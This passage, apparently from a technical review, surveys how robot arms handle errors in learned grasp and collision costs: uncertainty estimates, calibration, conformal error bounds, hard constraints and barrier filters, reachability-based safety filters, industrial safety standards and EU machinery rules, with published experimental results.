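A real arm tried the five best grasps for each of ten household objects. It succeeded 35% of the time with only the visible surface, 51% with the completed shape, and 58% with the completed shape and the uncertainty penalty. For the mug, the rates were 30%, 56% and 68%. Part of the last gain may come from averaging, since the method with the penalty also replaced a single completed shape with the mean of 60. Because the penalty sums over points, a grasp that encloses more of the object gets a larger penalty even if every point is equally certain. The penalty's weight, W, was 100,000 for one grasp scorer and 0.1 for another because their scales differ.

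Re-ranking always puts some grasp first, however doubtful. *UNCLE-Grasp* (Mansour, Abouzeid and colleagues, 2026) lets a strawberry-picking robot decline to grasp. The system generates several plausible shapes for a fruit half hidden by leaves and computes, for each shape, how firmly the available grasps could hold it. The robot reaches for the fruit only if the mean of these scores minus z times their spread is above zero. When leaves hid about 87% of the fruit, a real arm succeeded in 80% of its attempts, compared with 48% for the best method without this rule, but it made fewer attempts. Refusing is more useful in strawberry picking, where the robot can return to a skipped fruit after clearing its neighbours, than when a robot is asked for one particular mug.

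Planners can also account for uncertainty without adding a penalty. Sarowar and Kim (2026), in *Pose accuracy is not grasp reliability*, studied a robot that knows an object's exact shape and estimates its pose from a camera image. The estimator passes the standard accuracy test on 99.7% of images, since the test allows an error of up to a tenth of the object's diameter. But grasps planned from its estimates succeeded in 79.1% of simulated scenes, compared with 85.6% when the planner had the true pose.

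Sarowar and Kim recorded the pose estimator's errors on labelled images. For each new image, they drew 16 errors from the most similar labelled images, applied each error to the estimated pose, and simulated every candidate grasp at all 16 resulting poses. The planner chose the grasp with the highest average success. A grasp that works only if the estimate is exact gets a low average, so no separate term for the spread is necessary. Success rose to 85.9%, about the same as with the true pose.

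Simulating the original estimate the same number of times, varying only friction and weight, gave 81.4%, and drawing errors from a simple bell curve gave 84.9%. Most of the gain therefore came from allowing for pose errors at all, though Sarowar and Kim stress the value of the estimator's real error pattern. The method raised planning time from 0.7 to 10.3 processor-seconds per scene. *Consensus-Driven Uncertainty for Robotic Grasping based on RGB Perception* (2025) takes a more direct approach and trains a small network to predict grasp success from the disagreement among three pose estimators.

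### Turning an energy into a probability

The energy in SE(3)-DiffusionFields is a negative log-density, so it measures how densely the training grasps cluster around a pose, not how often grasps there succeed. If a training set holds 900 handle grasps and 100 rim grasps, spread over regions of equal size, the handle's energy is lower by about log 9, or 2.2. That difference comes from how the data was collected, since every grasp in the set succeeded. A model trained only on successful grasps also cannot learn how often grasps fail.

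Lei, Jiang and Daniilidis (2025), in *ActiveGrasp*, set out to make the energy match the success rate. Their network outputs two scores for a grasp, a_S for success and a_F for failure, and converts them into probabilities:

p_S = exp(a_S) / (exp(a_S) + exp(a_F) + 2)

p_F = exp(a_F) / (exp(a_S) + exp(a_F) + 2)

The energies are −log p_S and −log p_F. Because of the 2 in the denominator, both probabilities can be small when a pose resembles neither the successes nor the failures.

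Like Urain and colleagues, Lei and colleagues trained the success energy on good grasps with denoising score matching. They trained the failure energy the same way on failed grasps. They also added a loss that penalizes the network only when it ranks a failure above a success. These losses made the energy level unstable, which Lei and colleagues attributed to the fixed temperature, the number T that scales the energy in exp(−E/T). The older model sets T to 1, but they let the network learn it.

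Lei and colleagues measured calibration with the expected calibration error. To calculate it, they grouped grasps by predicted probability and found the gap between each group's average prediction and the share of its grasps that succeeded. If 50 grasps have predictions near 90% and 35 of them succeed, the gap is about 0.2. The error is the average gap, weighted by group size. A model that gave every grasp the same average success rate would score almost perfectly but could not help a robot choose between a handle and a rim, so they also reported average precision, which measures how well the model ranks good grasps above bad ones.

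To test the model without influence from camera placement, they put a simulated gripper directly at the predicted poses and added the changes one at a time.

| Version of the model | Average precision | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| SE(3)-DiffusionFields | 34.7 | 0.35 |
| With the surrounding scene as input | 66.0 | 0.30 |
| With the ranking loss | 83.3 | 0.17 |
| With failed grasps in score matching | 83.1 | 0.08 |
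| With learned temperature | 87.8 | 0.05 |

Giving the model the surrounding scene improved ranking the most but did little to improve calibration. Most of the improvement in calibration came from the ranking loss and from training on failed grasps. Training on failed grasps also made the generated poses slightly worse, but the learned temperature reversed this.

The complete system uses the probabilities to decide where to look. Entropy, the standard measure of how unpredictable an outcome is, is highest for a grasp with a 50% chance of success and almost zero for one near 0% or 100%. The robot moves its camera to the view that should reduce the average entropy most. In simulation, an arm had to pick a target out of ten objects dropped on a table. It started with two fixed views and chose two more. Each method made 400 attempts.

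| Grasp model | How the robot chose its views | Success | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SE(3)-DiffusionFields | ActiveNGF, an earlier method | 58.25% | 0.40 |
| With scene input, not calibrated | ActiveGrasp | 73.00% | 0.28 |
| Calibrated | ActiveNGF | 74.00% | 0.06 |
| Calibrated | At random | 74.25% | 0.06 |
| Calibrated | At random, with eight extra views | 76.50% | 0.05 |
| Calibrated | ActiveGrasp | 79.00% | 0.02 |

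The first and last rows differ in both the model and the choice of views, so calibration alone does not explain the rise from 58% to 79%. With ActiveNGF choosing the views in both cases, the new model raised success by about 16 points and cut the calibration error from 0.40 to 0.06, but it also had the scene as input. The fairest test of calibration compares the two models that both take the scene as input and use ActiveGrasp's views. In that comparison, success rose by 6 points and the error fell from 0.28 to 0.02. With the calibrated model, choosing views by entropy instead of at random raised success by nearly 5 points.

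Those last 5 points are uncertain, because with 400 attempts each, chance alone could produce a gap of that size fairly often. Lei and colleagues also tried four values of one setting in the same simulation, with success rates between 75.5% and 79%, and used the best value in the main comparison. Tests on a real arm gave some support. With the calibrated model in every case, the arm succeeded in 26 of 30 attempts using ActiveGrasp's views and in 20 or 21 using those of three other methods.

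### Error bounds from conformal prediction

The spread of an ensemble's predictions has no fixed relation to the size of the error, and calibration describes only averages over many grasps. Conformal prediction uses a model's errors on held-out data to compute an error bound that holds with a chosen probability. It works regardless of how the model works, but assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the held-out data.

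*Conformalized Reachable Sets for Obstacle Avoidance With Spheres* (Kwon, Michaux and colleagues, 2024) applies conformal prediction to an arm's collision check. Its planner, CROWS, divides each motion into short time intervals. For each interval, a neural network predicts a sphere around each joint that should contain the joint throughout the interval. The planner joins neighbouring spheres into tapered capsules that cover the links. If a predicted sphere is too small or in the wrong place, part of the forearm could lie outside the capsules, and the planner would not detect that part touching the shelf.

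The first step is to define a nonconformity score, a number for how wrong one prediction was. If the true sphere has centre c and radius r, and the network predicts ĉ and r̂, the score is

δ = max(‖c − ĉ‖ + r − r̂, 0)

The farthest point of the true sphere is ‖c − ĉ‖ + r from the predicted centre, so δ is the smallest increase in the predicted radius that would enclose the true sphere. If the predicted centre is off by 0.4 cm and the predicted radius is 0.1 cm too small, δ is 0.5 cm.

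The next step computes δ for n examples that the network did not train on, sorts the scores, and takes the one at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, counting from the smallest. The brackets mean rounding up, and α is the chosen error rate. This score, Δ, becomes the safety buffer. If the new case comes from the same source as the n old ones, its score is equally likely to fall at any of the n + 1 places in the combined order. The chance that it is no larger than Δ is therefore at least 1 − α. *Seeing with Partial Certainty* (2025) gives the standard result with its upper limit:

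1 − α ≤ probability that the bound holds ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

Kwon and colleagues used 100,000 calibration samples and set α to 0.001. The buffers ranged from 0.05 cm near the base of the arm to 0.75 cm at the far end.

The guarantee above is an average over all the calibration sets an engineer might have drawn, and an unlucky set would give a buffer that is too small. Kwon and colleagues therefore use a stronger version that holds, at a chosen confidence, for the set actually drawn. It replaces α with a slightly larger error rate, ε. A larger sample lowers ε. For 99% confidence, their formula gives about 0.00125 with 100,000 samples and about 0.0046 with 1,000.

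At planning time, CROWS enlarges every predicted sphere by its buffer and requires, as a hard constraint, that the enlarged shape stay clear of all obstacles. An arm with seven joints has eight spheres, including one at the end of the arm. If each contains the true sphere with probability at least 1 − ε, the chance that no collision occurs during one interval is at least

(1 − ε)⁸

which is 99.2% for an ε of 0.001. The proof multiplies the eight probabilities, which is valid if the errors are independent. Errors that one network makes about one motion probably are not. The repair costs almost nothing: adding the eight error rates, which needs no independence, gives 1 − 8ε, also 99.2%.

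The bound weakens over a long motion because the theorem covers only one interval. Multiplying over m intervals gives (1 − ε)⁸ᵐ, which is 92% for 10 intervals and 45% for 100. Without independence, the error rates must be added instead, and the bound for 100 intervals falls to 20%. The real risk may be far smaller, since a network that is accurate in one interval will probably be accurate in the next, but the theorem does not establish this. Guaranteeing 99% over 100 intervals this way would require an ε of about 0.0000125. The buffer would then be the largest of the 100,000 calibration errors, even before any allowance for an unlucky calibration set.

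Kwon and colleagues simulated a seven-joint arm among 10, 20 or 40 randomly placed boxes, with 100 scenes for each number of boxes, and in 14 household-like scenes. They compared CROWS with six other planners, including SPARROWS, which computes the spheres by exact geometry.

| Planner | Successes, 10 boxes | 20 boxes | 40 boxes | Household scenes | Collisions in 314 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
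| CROWS | 87 | 58 | 37 | 13 of 14 | 0 |
| SPARROWS | 87 | 62 | 40 | 14 of 14 | 0 |
| ARMTD | 56 | 17 | 0 | 8 of 14 | 0 |
| CHOMP | 76 | 40 | 15 | 10 of 14 | 0 |
| cuRobo | 59 | 45 | 22 | 5 of 14 | 183 |
| MPOT | 58 | 23 | 9 | 6 of 14 | 218 |
| TrajOpt | 33 | 9 | 6 | 5 of 14 | 261 |

CROWS often failed to reach the goal in the crowded scenes, but it had no collisions in 314 trials, which is consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 1% per trial. Kwon and colleagues did not run CROWS without its buffers, so the table does not show how many collisions the conformal step prevented. Much of CROWS's advantage over the last three planners may come from covering whole time intervals instead of checking the arm at separate moments. The learned spheres made planning slightly faster than in SPARROWS. With 40 boxes, CROWS took 0.21 seconds per step and SPARROWS took 0.24.

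The test was also simple for the collision check, because the boxes did not move, their sides lined up with the axes of the room, and the planner knew exactly where they were. The simulation did not check whether the arm struck itself. Kwon and colleagues also ran the planner on a real arm without collisions, but do not report the number of trials. The bound covers only the network's errors about the space the arm sweeps through, so it would not account for a camera misplacing the shelf board by 2 cm. It applies to motions that resemble the calibration samples, but an optimiser may choose motions that do not.

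Later researchers have extended conformal prediction to other learned parts of a robot. Sarowar and Kim applied it to grasps. For each grasp their planner selected, the method returned the set of outcomes that could not be ruled out: success, failure, both or neither. With an error rate of 10%, it returned "success" alone in 85% of test scenes, and 97.2% of those grasps succeeded, compared with 90.4% when planning on a single pose estimate. Sarowar and Kim call these figures observations. The conformal guarantee applies to all the sets together, not to the success rate of the grasps marked "success". It also requires interchangeable examples, but their images came from continuous video.

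MS, Dsouza and Prakash (2025) used conformal prediction in *CPED-NCBFs* to set the margins of a learned barrier function, which separates safe states from unsafe ones. They tested it on a moving point and a simple wheeled vehicle, both much easier than an arm. Standard conformal prediction does not account for how uncertainty varies with the robot's observations and operating conditions, so *Learnable Conformal Prediction* learns the nonconformity score from context.

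Risk accumulates over a long motion, so *Provably Safe Trajectory Generation for Manipulators Under Motion and Environmental Uncertainties* (2026) bounds the probability of a collision over the whole planning horizon as well as in each planning cycle. It combines a neural network with a separate check of collision risk. Unlike CROWS, it allows for uncertainty about where the obstacles are and how accurately the arm follows its plan. In a demonstration, a real robot arm reached its target while avoiding a person's arms, whose position was known only approximately.

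## The case for enforcing safety outside the learned cost

In this third line of research, the learned cost chooses among motions, but a separate rule decides which motions are safe. A network may still rank a handle grasp above a rim grasp, but the rule determines whether the forearm may enter the space occupied by the shelf board, and no grasp score can override it. Better training makes errors in the cost rarer, and an uncertainty estimate shows where to expect them, but neither limits what the arm does when the cost is badly wrong and the estimate misses the error. A separate rule can limit the arm's motion in that case, as long as the rule itself is correct.

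### Penalties and hard constraints

Suppose a planner compares three ways of fetching the mug. As in the earlier shelf example, the collision penalty is a weight times the overlap depth in metres.

| Motion | Learned grasp cost | Overlap with board | Total, weight 10 | Total, weight 20 | With a hard constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rim grasp, arm clear of the board | 0.40 | none | 0.40 | 0.40 | Chosen |
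| Handle grasp, forearm in the board | 0.10 | 2 cm | 0.30 | 0.50 | Rejected |
| Unfamiliar grasp that the network scores wrongly | −0.60 | 4 cm | −0.20 | 0.20 | Rejected |

A penalty prevents a collision only if its weight exceeds the amount by which the learned cost falls per metre of overlap, which is 15 for the handle grasp and 25 for the unfamiliar one. At a weight of 10, both colliding motions therefore have a lower total cost than the safe one. At 20, only the unfamiliar grasp does. For a neural network, engineers rarely know the largest such fall in advance, because the output for an unfamiliar input can be far from anything seen in training.

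A hard constraint changes the problem to

minimise c(τ) subject to d(τ) > 0

where c is the cost and d(τ) is the smallest distance between the arm and any obstacle during the motion. However low the network's score for the unfamiliar grasp, the planner cannot choose it, because d is negative.

In *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning*, Ravula and Ramesh (2026) tested the effect of raising the weight on a collision penalty. They simulated a Franka arm reaching past a fixed cylinder, with a collision classifier as the penalty. Raising the weight from 0.5 to 10 increased the share of plans that avoided the cylinder from 60.4% to 70.0%, but reduced the share that reached the target from 91.0% to 78.2%. Some of the difficulty came from the classifier's flat regions, where a gradient planner has little gradient to follow, so a smoother penalty might have done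 better.

A drawback of hard constraints is that sometimes no motion satisfies them. Several planners of this kind therefore end every plan with a braking manoeuvre and check that manoeuvre too. If the planner cannot find a safe continuation in time, the arm carries out the stop that the planner has already checked, and the robot fails by standing still without the mug.

### Enclosing the whole motion

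A planner that checks a constraint only at separate moments can miss a collision between them. If it checks every tenth of a second, an elbow moving at 1 m/s travels 10 cm between checks, far enough to pass through a thin shelf board.

Michaux, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Planning for Articulated Robots Using Reachability-based Obstacle Avoidance With Spheres*, closed this gap with SPARROWS, the predecessor of CROWS. It computes a reachable set, which here means a region that contains every point the arm passes through during an interval of time. Kwon and colleagues restate the method in these steps:

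1. Describe each candidate motion by a short list of parameters, k, which together with the arm's present position and velocity fixes the whole trajectory.
2. Divide the motion into short time intervals and enclose the joints and links in spheres, as in CROWS, but compute the spheres geometrically instead of predicting them with a network.
3. Compute the exact signed distance from the spheres to every obstacle.
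4. Search for the k with the lowest cost, subject to all these distances being positive and to limits on the joints' angles and speeds.

The third step takes little computation with spheres. The distance from a sphere to an obstacle is the distance from the sphere's centre to the obstacle minus the sphere's radius, so the planner needs only distances from points. Michaux and colleagues derived an exact algorithm for the distance from a point to a zonotope, a type of symmetrical solid that includes boxes.

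The cost appears only in the last step, and the proof that the spheres enclose the arm does not involve it. In the published planner, the cost measures progress towards a goal configuration. An engineer could add a learned grasp energy to it. A bad energy could make the arm reach for the wrong part of the mug or prevent the planner from finding a plan, but the constraint would still exclude any motion whose spheres touch the board.

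The spheres enclose more space than the arm sweeps through, so the planner also rejects some motions that are safe. In the simulated comparison with CROWS, SPARROWS had no collisions but often failed to reach the goal in crowded scenes. The guarantee also assumes that the obstacles' positions are known and that the obstacles are convex solids with flat faces. A real shelf of dishes meets neither condition exactly, so someone has to enclose each dish in such a solid and allow for camera error.

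*RAIL* (2024) applies the same kind of check to a policy trained to imitate demonstrations, which has no cost function. It divides the motion into short intervals. For each interval, it bounds the sines and cosines of the joint angles, uses those bounds to enclose every rotation the joints could make, and from these computes a region that contains the moving arm. Bounds over the whole trajectory would be very loose, because they would allow the shoulder's position at the start to combine with the elbow's position at the end.

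### Correcting one command at a time

An arm may need protection after planning has finished, for example when a person reaches into the shelf. A control barrier function does this by limiting how quickly the arm may use up its remaining margin. It is a function h that is positive at safe configurations and negative at unsafe ones. If u is the list of joint velocities sent to the arm, each command must satisfy

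∇h · u + ∂h/∂t + αh ≥ 0

The first term is the change in h that comes from the arm's own motion, and the second is the change that comes from moving obstacles. The positive number α sets how cautious the rule is. The inequality means h may fall no faster than αh, so the permitted speed of approach shrinks with the margin. If h starts at h₀, it stays at or above h₀e^(−αt), which never reaches zero.

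The safety filter is a small optimisation problem that the controller solves many times a second:

u* = the u that minimises ‖u − ū‖², subject to the inequality and the joint speed limits

where ū is the command that the planner or controller wanted to send. If ū satisfies the inequality, u* equals ū and nothing changes. Suppose that h is the distance to contact measured in joint angles, that it stands at 0.2 radians, and that α is 1 per second. A command that closes the distance at 0.5 radians per second while also moving sideways at 0.3 breaks the rule. The filter reduces the approach to 0.2 and leaves the sideways motion at 0.3. When the margin has shrunk to 0.05 radians, the arm may approach at only 0.05 radians per second.

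For a robot arm, the difficult part is finding the barrier function h. In *Neural Configuration-Space Barriers for Manipulation Planning and Control*, Long, Lee and colleagues (2025) used two neural networks, one to estimate the joint-space distance to each point seen by a depth camera and one to estimate the distance to self-collision. The barrier is the smaller of the two distances. The inequality, the optimisation and the speed limits are still written by hand.

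A robust version of the filter accounts for possible errors in the learned distance. It repeats the network's prediction with Monte Carlo dropout and keeps ten samples of the distance, its gradient and the effect of obstacle motion. The command must then satisfy the inequality with at least 90% probability under every probability distribution within a set radius of the samples' empirical distribution.

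They simulated a six-joint arm beside a shelf, with 50 trials in a static scene and 50 with three moving obstacles.

| Controller | Success, static scene | Success, moving obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the planned path, no filter | 68% | 18% |
| With an ordinary barrier filter | 88% | 70% |
| Sampling controller that replans at every step | 90% | 86% |
| With the robust barrier filter | 100% | 100% |

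The ordinary and robust filters use the same learned distance, so the last gain comes from allowing for error in that distance. The robust filter thus combines enforcing safety outside the cost with estimating uncertainty. Fifty successes in a row are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 6%, and the simulated controllers knew the obstacles' positions and velocities. Long and colleagues also ran 20 trials on a real arm, estimating obstacle velocities from printed markers, and describe its behaviour as similar to the simulation.

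The remaining learned parts can still affect safety. On held-out data, the obstacle network's average error was 0.041 radians and its root-mean-square error, which gives more weight to large mistakes, was 0.073, while the planner's safety margin was 0.05. Long and colleagues accept that some planned paths may therefore be unsafe and rely on the filter to correct them during execution. However, the filter is not guaranteed to find a permissible command. If an obstacle approaches faster than the arm can retreat, no command u satisfies both the inequality and the speed limits, although this never happened in their experiments.

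Ravula and Ramesh tested a filter whose barrier depends more heavily on learning. They trained the barrier on the compressed, seven-number description of the arm's state that their planner uses. With the fixed cylinder, the filter raised success to 75.6%, compared with 63.6% for the best of 35 penalty settings, but 18% of the filtered plans still hit the cylinder. The barrier was only approximately right, and the filter's correction treated it as linear when it was not.

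With cylinders of random size and position, success fell to 33.0%, compared with 70.5% for the penalty-based planner under matching conditions. Ravula and Ramesh trained the barrier on steps taken by a planner that ignores obstacles, and in the random scenes its value before any correction was often negative, averaging −0.28. With their best setting for those scenes, a state at −0.28 satisfies the rule if the next state is at about −0.27, which is still in collision. The rule is meant to keep a safe arm safe and may not bring it back once it has become unsafe. Moving a learned function from the cost into a constraint prevents other terms from outweighing it but does not correct its errors.

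### Allowing for momentum

Distance to the nearest obstacle can be a poor measure of safety when the arm is moving quickly. Suppose the gripper is 10 cm from the board, moving towards it at 1 m/s, and can decelerate at no more than 4 m/s². It needs 12.5 cm to stop, so it will hit the board whatever the controller does, even though the distance is still positive.

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability finds such states in advance. It starts with a margin function ℓ, whose sign says whether a state is already a failure, and computes a value V:

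V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }

Here s is the state, including velocities, a is an action, and f(s, a) is the state that follows. V is the worst margin the robot will reach from s if it acts as safely as possible from now on. In the example, ℓ is 10 cm and V is −2.5 cm. A negative V means failure is unavoidable, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. The calculation also gives a fallback policy, which always takes the action that leads to the state with the highest V. V can also serve as a barrier function, so there is no need to invent one.

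V is hard to compute. The standard method stores it on a grid covering all possible states. The state of a seven-joint arm consists of seven angles and seven velocities, so a grid with 50 values for each would have about 6 × 10²³ points. Researchers therefore approximate V with neural networks, which generally gives up the formal guarantee.

In *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, Derajić (2026) found a way to keep part of the safety guarantee. The equation shows that V can never exceed ℓ, so V equals ℓ minus a non-negative correction. If ℓ comes from ordinary geometry and the network learns only the correction, the result is never positive inside a known obstacle, however wrong the network is. The network can still make the correction too small and class a state as safe when a collision is unavoidable. Derajić tested the approach on ground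 and flying robots, with models of up to 13 state variables.

### When the failure is a spill

The main objection to all these devices is that they need a formula for failure, which exists for a collision but not for a spilled drink or a crushed paper cup. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a robot that pulls a mug out of a cupboard so fast that other dishes fall and break. Forbidding contact would not solve this, since the arm may have to nudge a dish aside to reach the mug in a crowded cupboard.

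Their reply is to learn what failure looks like and keep that knowledge separate from the task. The resulting component, a latent safety filter, applies Hamilton-Jacobi reachability to the predictions of a world model:

1. Train the world model on recordings of the robot, including some in which it fails.
2. Label the recorded images as safe or failed, and train a classifier on the model's compressed description of each image. The classifier serves as ℓ.
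3. Learn V and the fallback policy by trial and error inside the world model, without further accidents on the real robot.
4. During use, predict the result of each proposed action. If V stays above a small threshold, carry out the action, and otherwise switch to the fallback policy.

In a simulated test, an arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It was allowed to touch and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over. In one recorded failure, V turned negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, and the classifier detected the fall at step 28, when they were down.

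Nakamura and colleagues trained the arm's task policy with a penalty for knocking the blocks over and tuned the weights of its reward. The policy still knocked one over in 36% of 50 runs. With the filter added, that rate fell to 20%, and the share of successful lifts rose from 64% to 80%. They also tried a filter based on the estimated risk of failure. With one threshold, 28% of runs failed and 4% ended without a lift; with a stricter one, 22% failed and 70% ended without a lift. The comparison favours the filter over the penalty, although with 50 runs each, the 16-point gap could partly be chance.

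The safety filter was then tested on a real Franka arm picking up an open bag of sweets. The training data contained 1,300 recordings: 1,000 of random movements, 150 of safe lifts and 150 of spills. A policy trained on bad demonstrations spilled sweets in 11 of 15 lifts without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills were of a single sweet. A policy trained on good demonstrations performed equally well with and without the filter. The same filter also worked when a person steered the arm by remote control, so one safety component could serve several controllers without retraining.

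A learned filter can be wrong for the same reasons as a learned cost. The filter built by Nakamura and colleagues worked with bags of another colour but failed to prevent spills from two kinds of bag made of stiffer material. They state that their implementation has no formal assurance, since errors in the world model, the classifier and the value function can combine. Separating the filter from the cost still helps, because the filter has a narrower job and a high grasp score cannot offset a predicted spill.

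Gaps in the world model's training data can make the filter too strict or too lenient. When Nakamura and colleagues trained a model of a simulated car on data with no right turns, the filter classed states as unsafe if the car could avoid failure only by turning right. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows the more dangerous error. In that study, the training data had no examples of a car entering a certain forbidden region, and the model predicted that a car entering it would jump back to a safe place. A filter trained on those predictions would class the manoeuvre as safe.

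Seo and colleagues therefore treat unfamiliar predictions as failures too. Their margin is

min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

where z is the predicted state, u measures disagreement among an ensemble of predictors, ε is a threshold and κ is a positive scaling factor. If u exceeds ε, the margin becomes negative even when the predicted state looks safe. They set ε by conformal prediction on held-out recordings, so that familiar transitions stay below it with a chosen probability. The guarantee does not cover how often a dangerous, unfamiliar transition rises above it.

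Switching between two policies can also keep the robot from completing its task. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, repeated the sweets task with a policy that spilled in 62% of 60 trials and succeeded in the rest. A switching filter prevented every spill, but success stayed at 38%, and the other 62% of trials ended with the bag still on the table. The LatentCBF filter from the same paper, which adjusts actions instead of switching policies, did better.

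### Speed, force and certification

A robot's controller can limit the arm's speed and force regardless of the planner's output, and it needs no model of the surrounding objects to do so. ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, covers such protections for people working near an arm. Its 2025 edition incorporates detailed guidance from an earlier technical specification.

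Under speed and separation monitoring, the arm must always be able to stop before it reaches a person. Leaving out allowances for sensor error, the required distance is

S = v_h(t_r + t_s) + v_r t_r + d_s

where v_h is the person's speed, v_r the robot's speed, t_r the reaction time, t_s the stopping time and d_s the braking distance. Take a person walking at the customary design speed of 1.6 m/s towards an arm moving at 0.5 m/s. If the arm reacts in 0.1 seconds and then brakes evenly over 0.3 seconds, S is about 77 cm. Power and force limiting instead permits contact but keeps its force and pressure below limits that depend on the part of the body. With either protection working, a bad learned cost can still make the arm drop the mug, but it cannot make the arm strike someone at full speed.

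Machinery standards also specify how reliable a safety function must be. Performance level d, a common requirement for robot arms, means an average of less than one dangerous hardware failure per million hours. Engineers calculate this rate from the known failure rates of parts such as switches and processors, and follow separate rules for writing and testing the software. A learned distance has no comparable failure rate, and even the conformal bound for CROWS covers only one short interval at a time.

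From 20 January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) requires outside assessment of some safety functions that use machine learning. Manufacturers may assess the conformity of most machines themselves, but products listed in Part A of Annex I need an outside assessor, known as a notified body. The list includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions. It also includes machines with such systems built in, though only the systems themselves need the outside assessment.

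This gives a manufacturer a practical reason to keep the learned cost out of the safety function. If the network only ranks grasps, while a conventional monitor limits speed and distance, the assessment of the safety function concerns the monitor, its sensors and the brakes. The manufacturer must still consider the network in the risk assessment of the whole machine, but can retrain it on new mugs without changing the component that protects people. If the network decides when the arm must stop, it becomes part of the safety function, and the earlier assessment may no longer hold after each retraining. The same would apply to a learned barrier or latent filter if people's safety depended on it. The Regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is arguable whether the term covers networks whose weights no longer change after training.

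Even with the network outside the safety function, the Regulation still prohibits a self-evolving control system designed to work with some autonomy from making a machine act outside its defined task and movement space. A fixed limit on where the arm may go can help meet that requirement, regardless of the learned cost's output.

The legal definition of a safety component concerns danger to people, so a filter that only protects dishes would not normally count as one. The manufacturer could use a learned filter for the dishes and a conventional monitor for the people. That division is harder to maintain if the mug contains hot coffee, because a spill could injure someone and no distance or speed limit would reliably prevent it.

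## Why learned costs err on unfamiliar objects and arm configurations

Researchers disagree about how many of a learned cost's errors could be removed with more and better training data. If nearly all could be, robots would need uncertainty estimates and separate safety checks only until engineers had collected that data. Robots would always need them if some errors remained regardless of the amount of data.

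A learned cost can assign the wrong value to a grasp or posture before any planner uses it, and planners tend to make the effect worse by favoring options with such errors. Many of these errors occur on inputs unlike the training data, which engineers call out of distribution, such as an arm posture the data never covered or a mug unlike the training objects. Others occur because the robot misjudges the mug's position or hidden side, or because the demonstrations fit several different costs.

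### Gaps in the configuration space

Suppose engineers train a network to estimate a seven-joint arm's distance from collision, using 100,000 random configurations. A grid with five values per joint would have about as many points, and if each joint turns through 300°, neighbouring values would be roughly 60° apart. The network can interpolate between its examples, but reaching a mug between two boards may require a posture far from all of them.

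The configurations that matter most for safety are also rare. *A Physics-Informed Collision Learning Framework for Collaborative Robot Motion Generation* (2026) addresses this problem for a pair of arms with 14 joints in total. Configurations in or near contact fill only a small part of the arms' joint space, so uniform random sampling mostly produces postures in which the arms are far apart. The proposed method computes the true distances between the arms' links for each candidate configuration and keeps the candidate only if it fills a gap in the data near the collision boundary. The training set has 100,000 configurations, the same number used for the competing methods, so the method changes which examples the network learns from without adding more.

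*From Configuration-Space Clearance to Feature-Space Margin* (Tubul, Tamar and colleagues, 2025) gives a number of examples sufficient for a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, to detect collisions with a chosen accuracy. The bound depends on clearance, the free space between robot and obstacles. Such classifiers generally need more examples when the two classes, here colliding and collision-free configurations, lie close together, as when the gripper has a centimetre to spare between the mug and the next dish.

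Dense sampling around one shelf may not help with the next. Soleymanzadeh and colleagues point out that a small change in the room can cause a large change in configuration space. Lowering the upper board by 2 cm might block every posture in which the elbow passes above the mug. The arm would then have to reach in from the side, with most of its joints at different angles.

Still, this source of error is the easiest to reduce with data. A simulator can compute the correct distance for any configuration and any shelf that engineers model, so exact labels are easy to produce. The hard part is choosing which shelves and postures to simulate.

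### Unfamiliar shapes, weights and materials

A network can learn new shapes from more examples, but a full mug may look the same from the side as an empty one, and a glazed mug may be more slippery than it looks. If two mugs produce identical images but need different grasps, a network that receives only the image must assign a given grasp the same cost on both. More examples would improve its estimate for the average mug, but only another measurement, such as weight measured at the wrist, could distinguish them.

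In *AdvGrasp*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2025) tested how much a small change in shape can weaken a grasp. They took 20 objects from GraspNet-1Billion, a large dataset of objects in clutter, and kept only grasps that lifted the objects in simulation. An optimiser then deformed each object slightly to increase gravity's twisting effect on the grasp or reduce the grasp's resistance to pushes.

With a two-finger gripper, the force needed to lift a 1 kg version rose for 14 of the 20 objects. For the strawberry, it rose from 8.3 to 33.2 newtons. The largest push the grasp could withstand fell for 16 of the 20. Wang and colleagues also 3D-printed two of the objects, including a soup can, and weighted them with lead to 1 kg. Using the same force, a real gripper lifted both originals but dropped both altered versions.

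The altered objects also misled a learned scorer called PointNetGPD. Most grasps on them had become bad in simulation, but PointNetGPD did not judge them accurately. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its reliance on local geometry. A change elsewhere on the object can shift the centre of mass without changing the surface near the fingers, so training PointNetGPD on more grasps of the same kind would not enable it to detect the shift. A network that received the whole visible shape might do better. Because the optimiser chose these shapes to cause failures, the experiment does not show how often ordinary objects cause them.

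GraspNet-1Billion is also a standard test of how well grasp detectors handle new objects. It has 100 training scenes and 90 test scenes, each recorded from 256 viewpoints. A third of the test scenes contain objects from the training set, a third contain similar objects, and a third contain novel ones. The test calculates whether each of a detector's 50 highest-scoring grasps could hold the object at several levels of friction. The result is an average precision, a ranking score out of 100.

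MMGNet, which combines depth measurements with colour images, is the best recent model with the Intel RealSense, one of the benchmark's two cameras. *MMGNet* (Cao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) lists the model's results beside those of earlier models.

| Model | Seen objects | Similar objects | Novel objects | Novel as a share of seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original baseline (2020) | 27.6 | 26.1 | 10.6 | 38% |
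| AnyGrasp | 66.1 | 56.1 | 24.8 | 38% |
| MMGNet (2026) | 77.5 | 70.8 | 32.7 | 42% |

Scores on both seen and novel objects have roughly tripled since 2020. The gap between them has grown from 17 points to 45, but the score on novel objects has risen slightly as a percentage of the score on seen objects.

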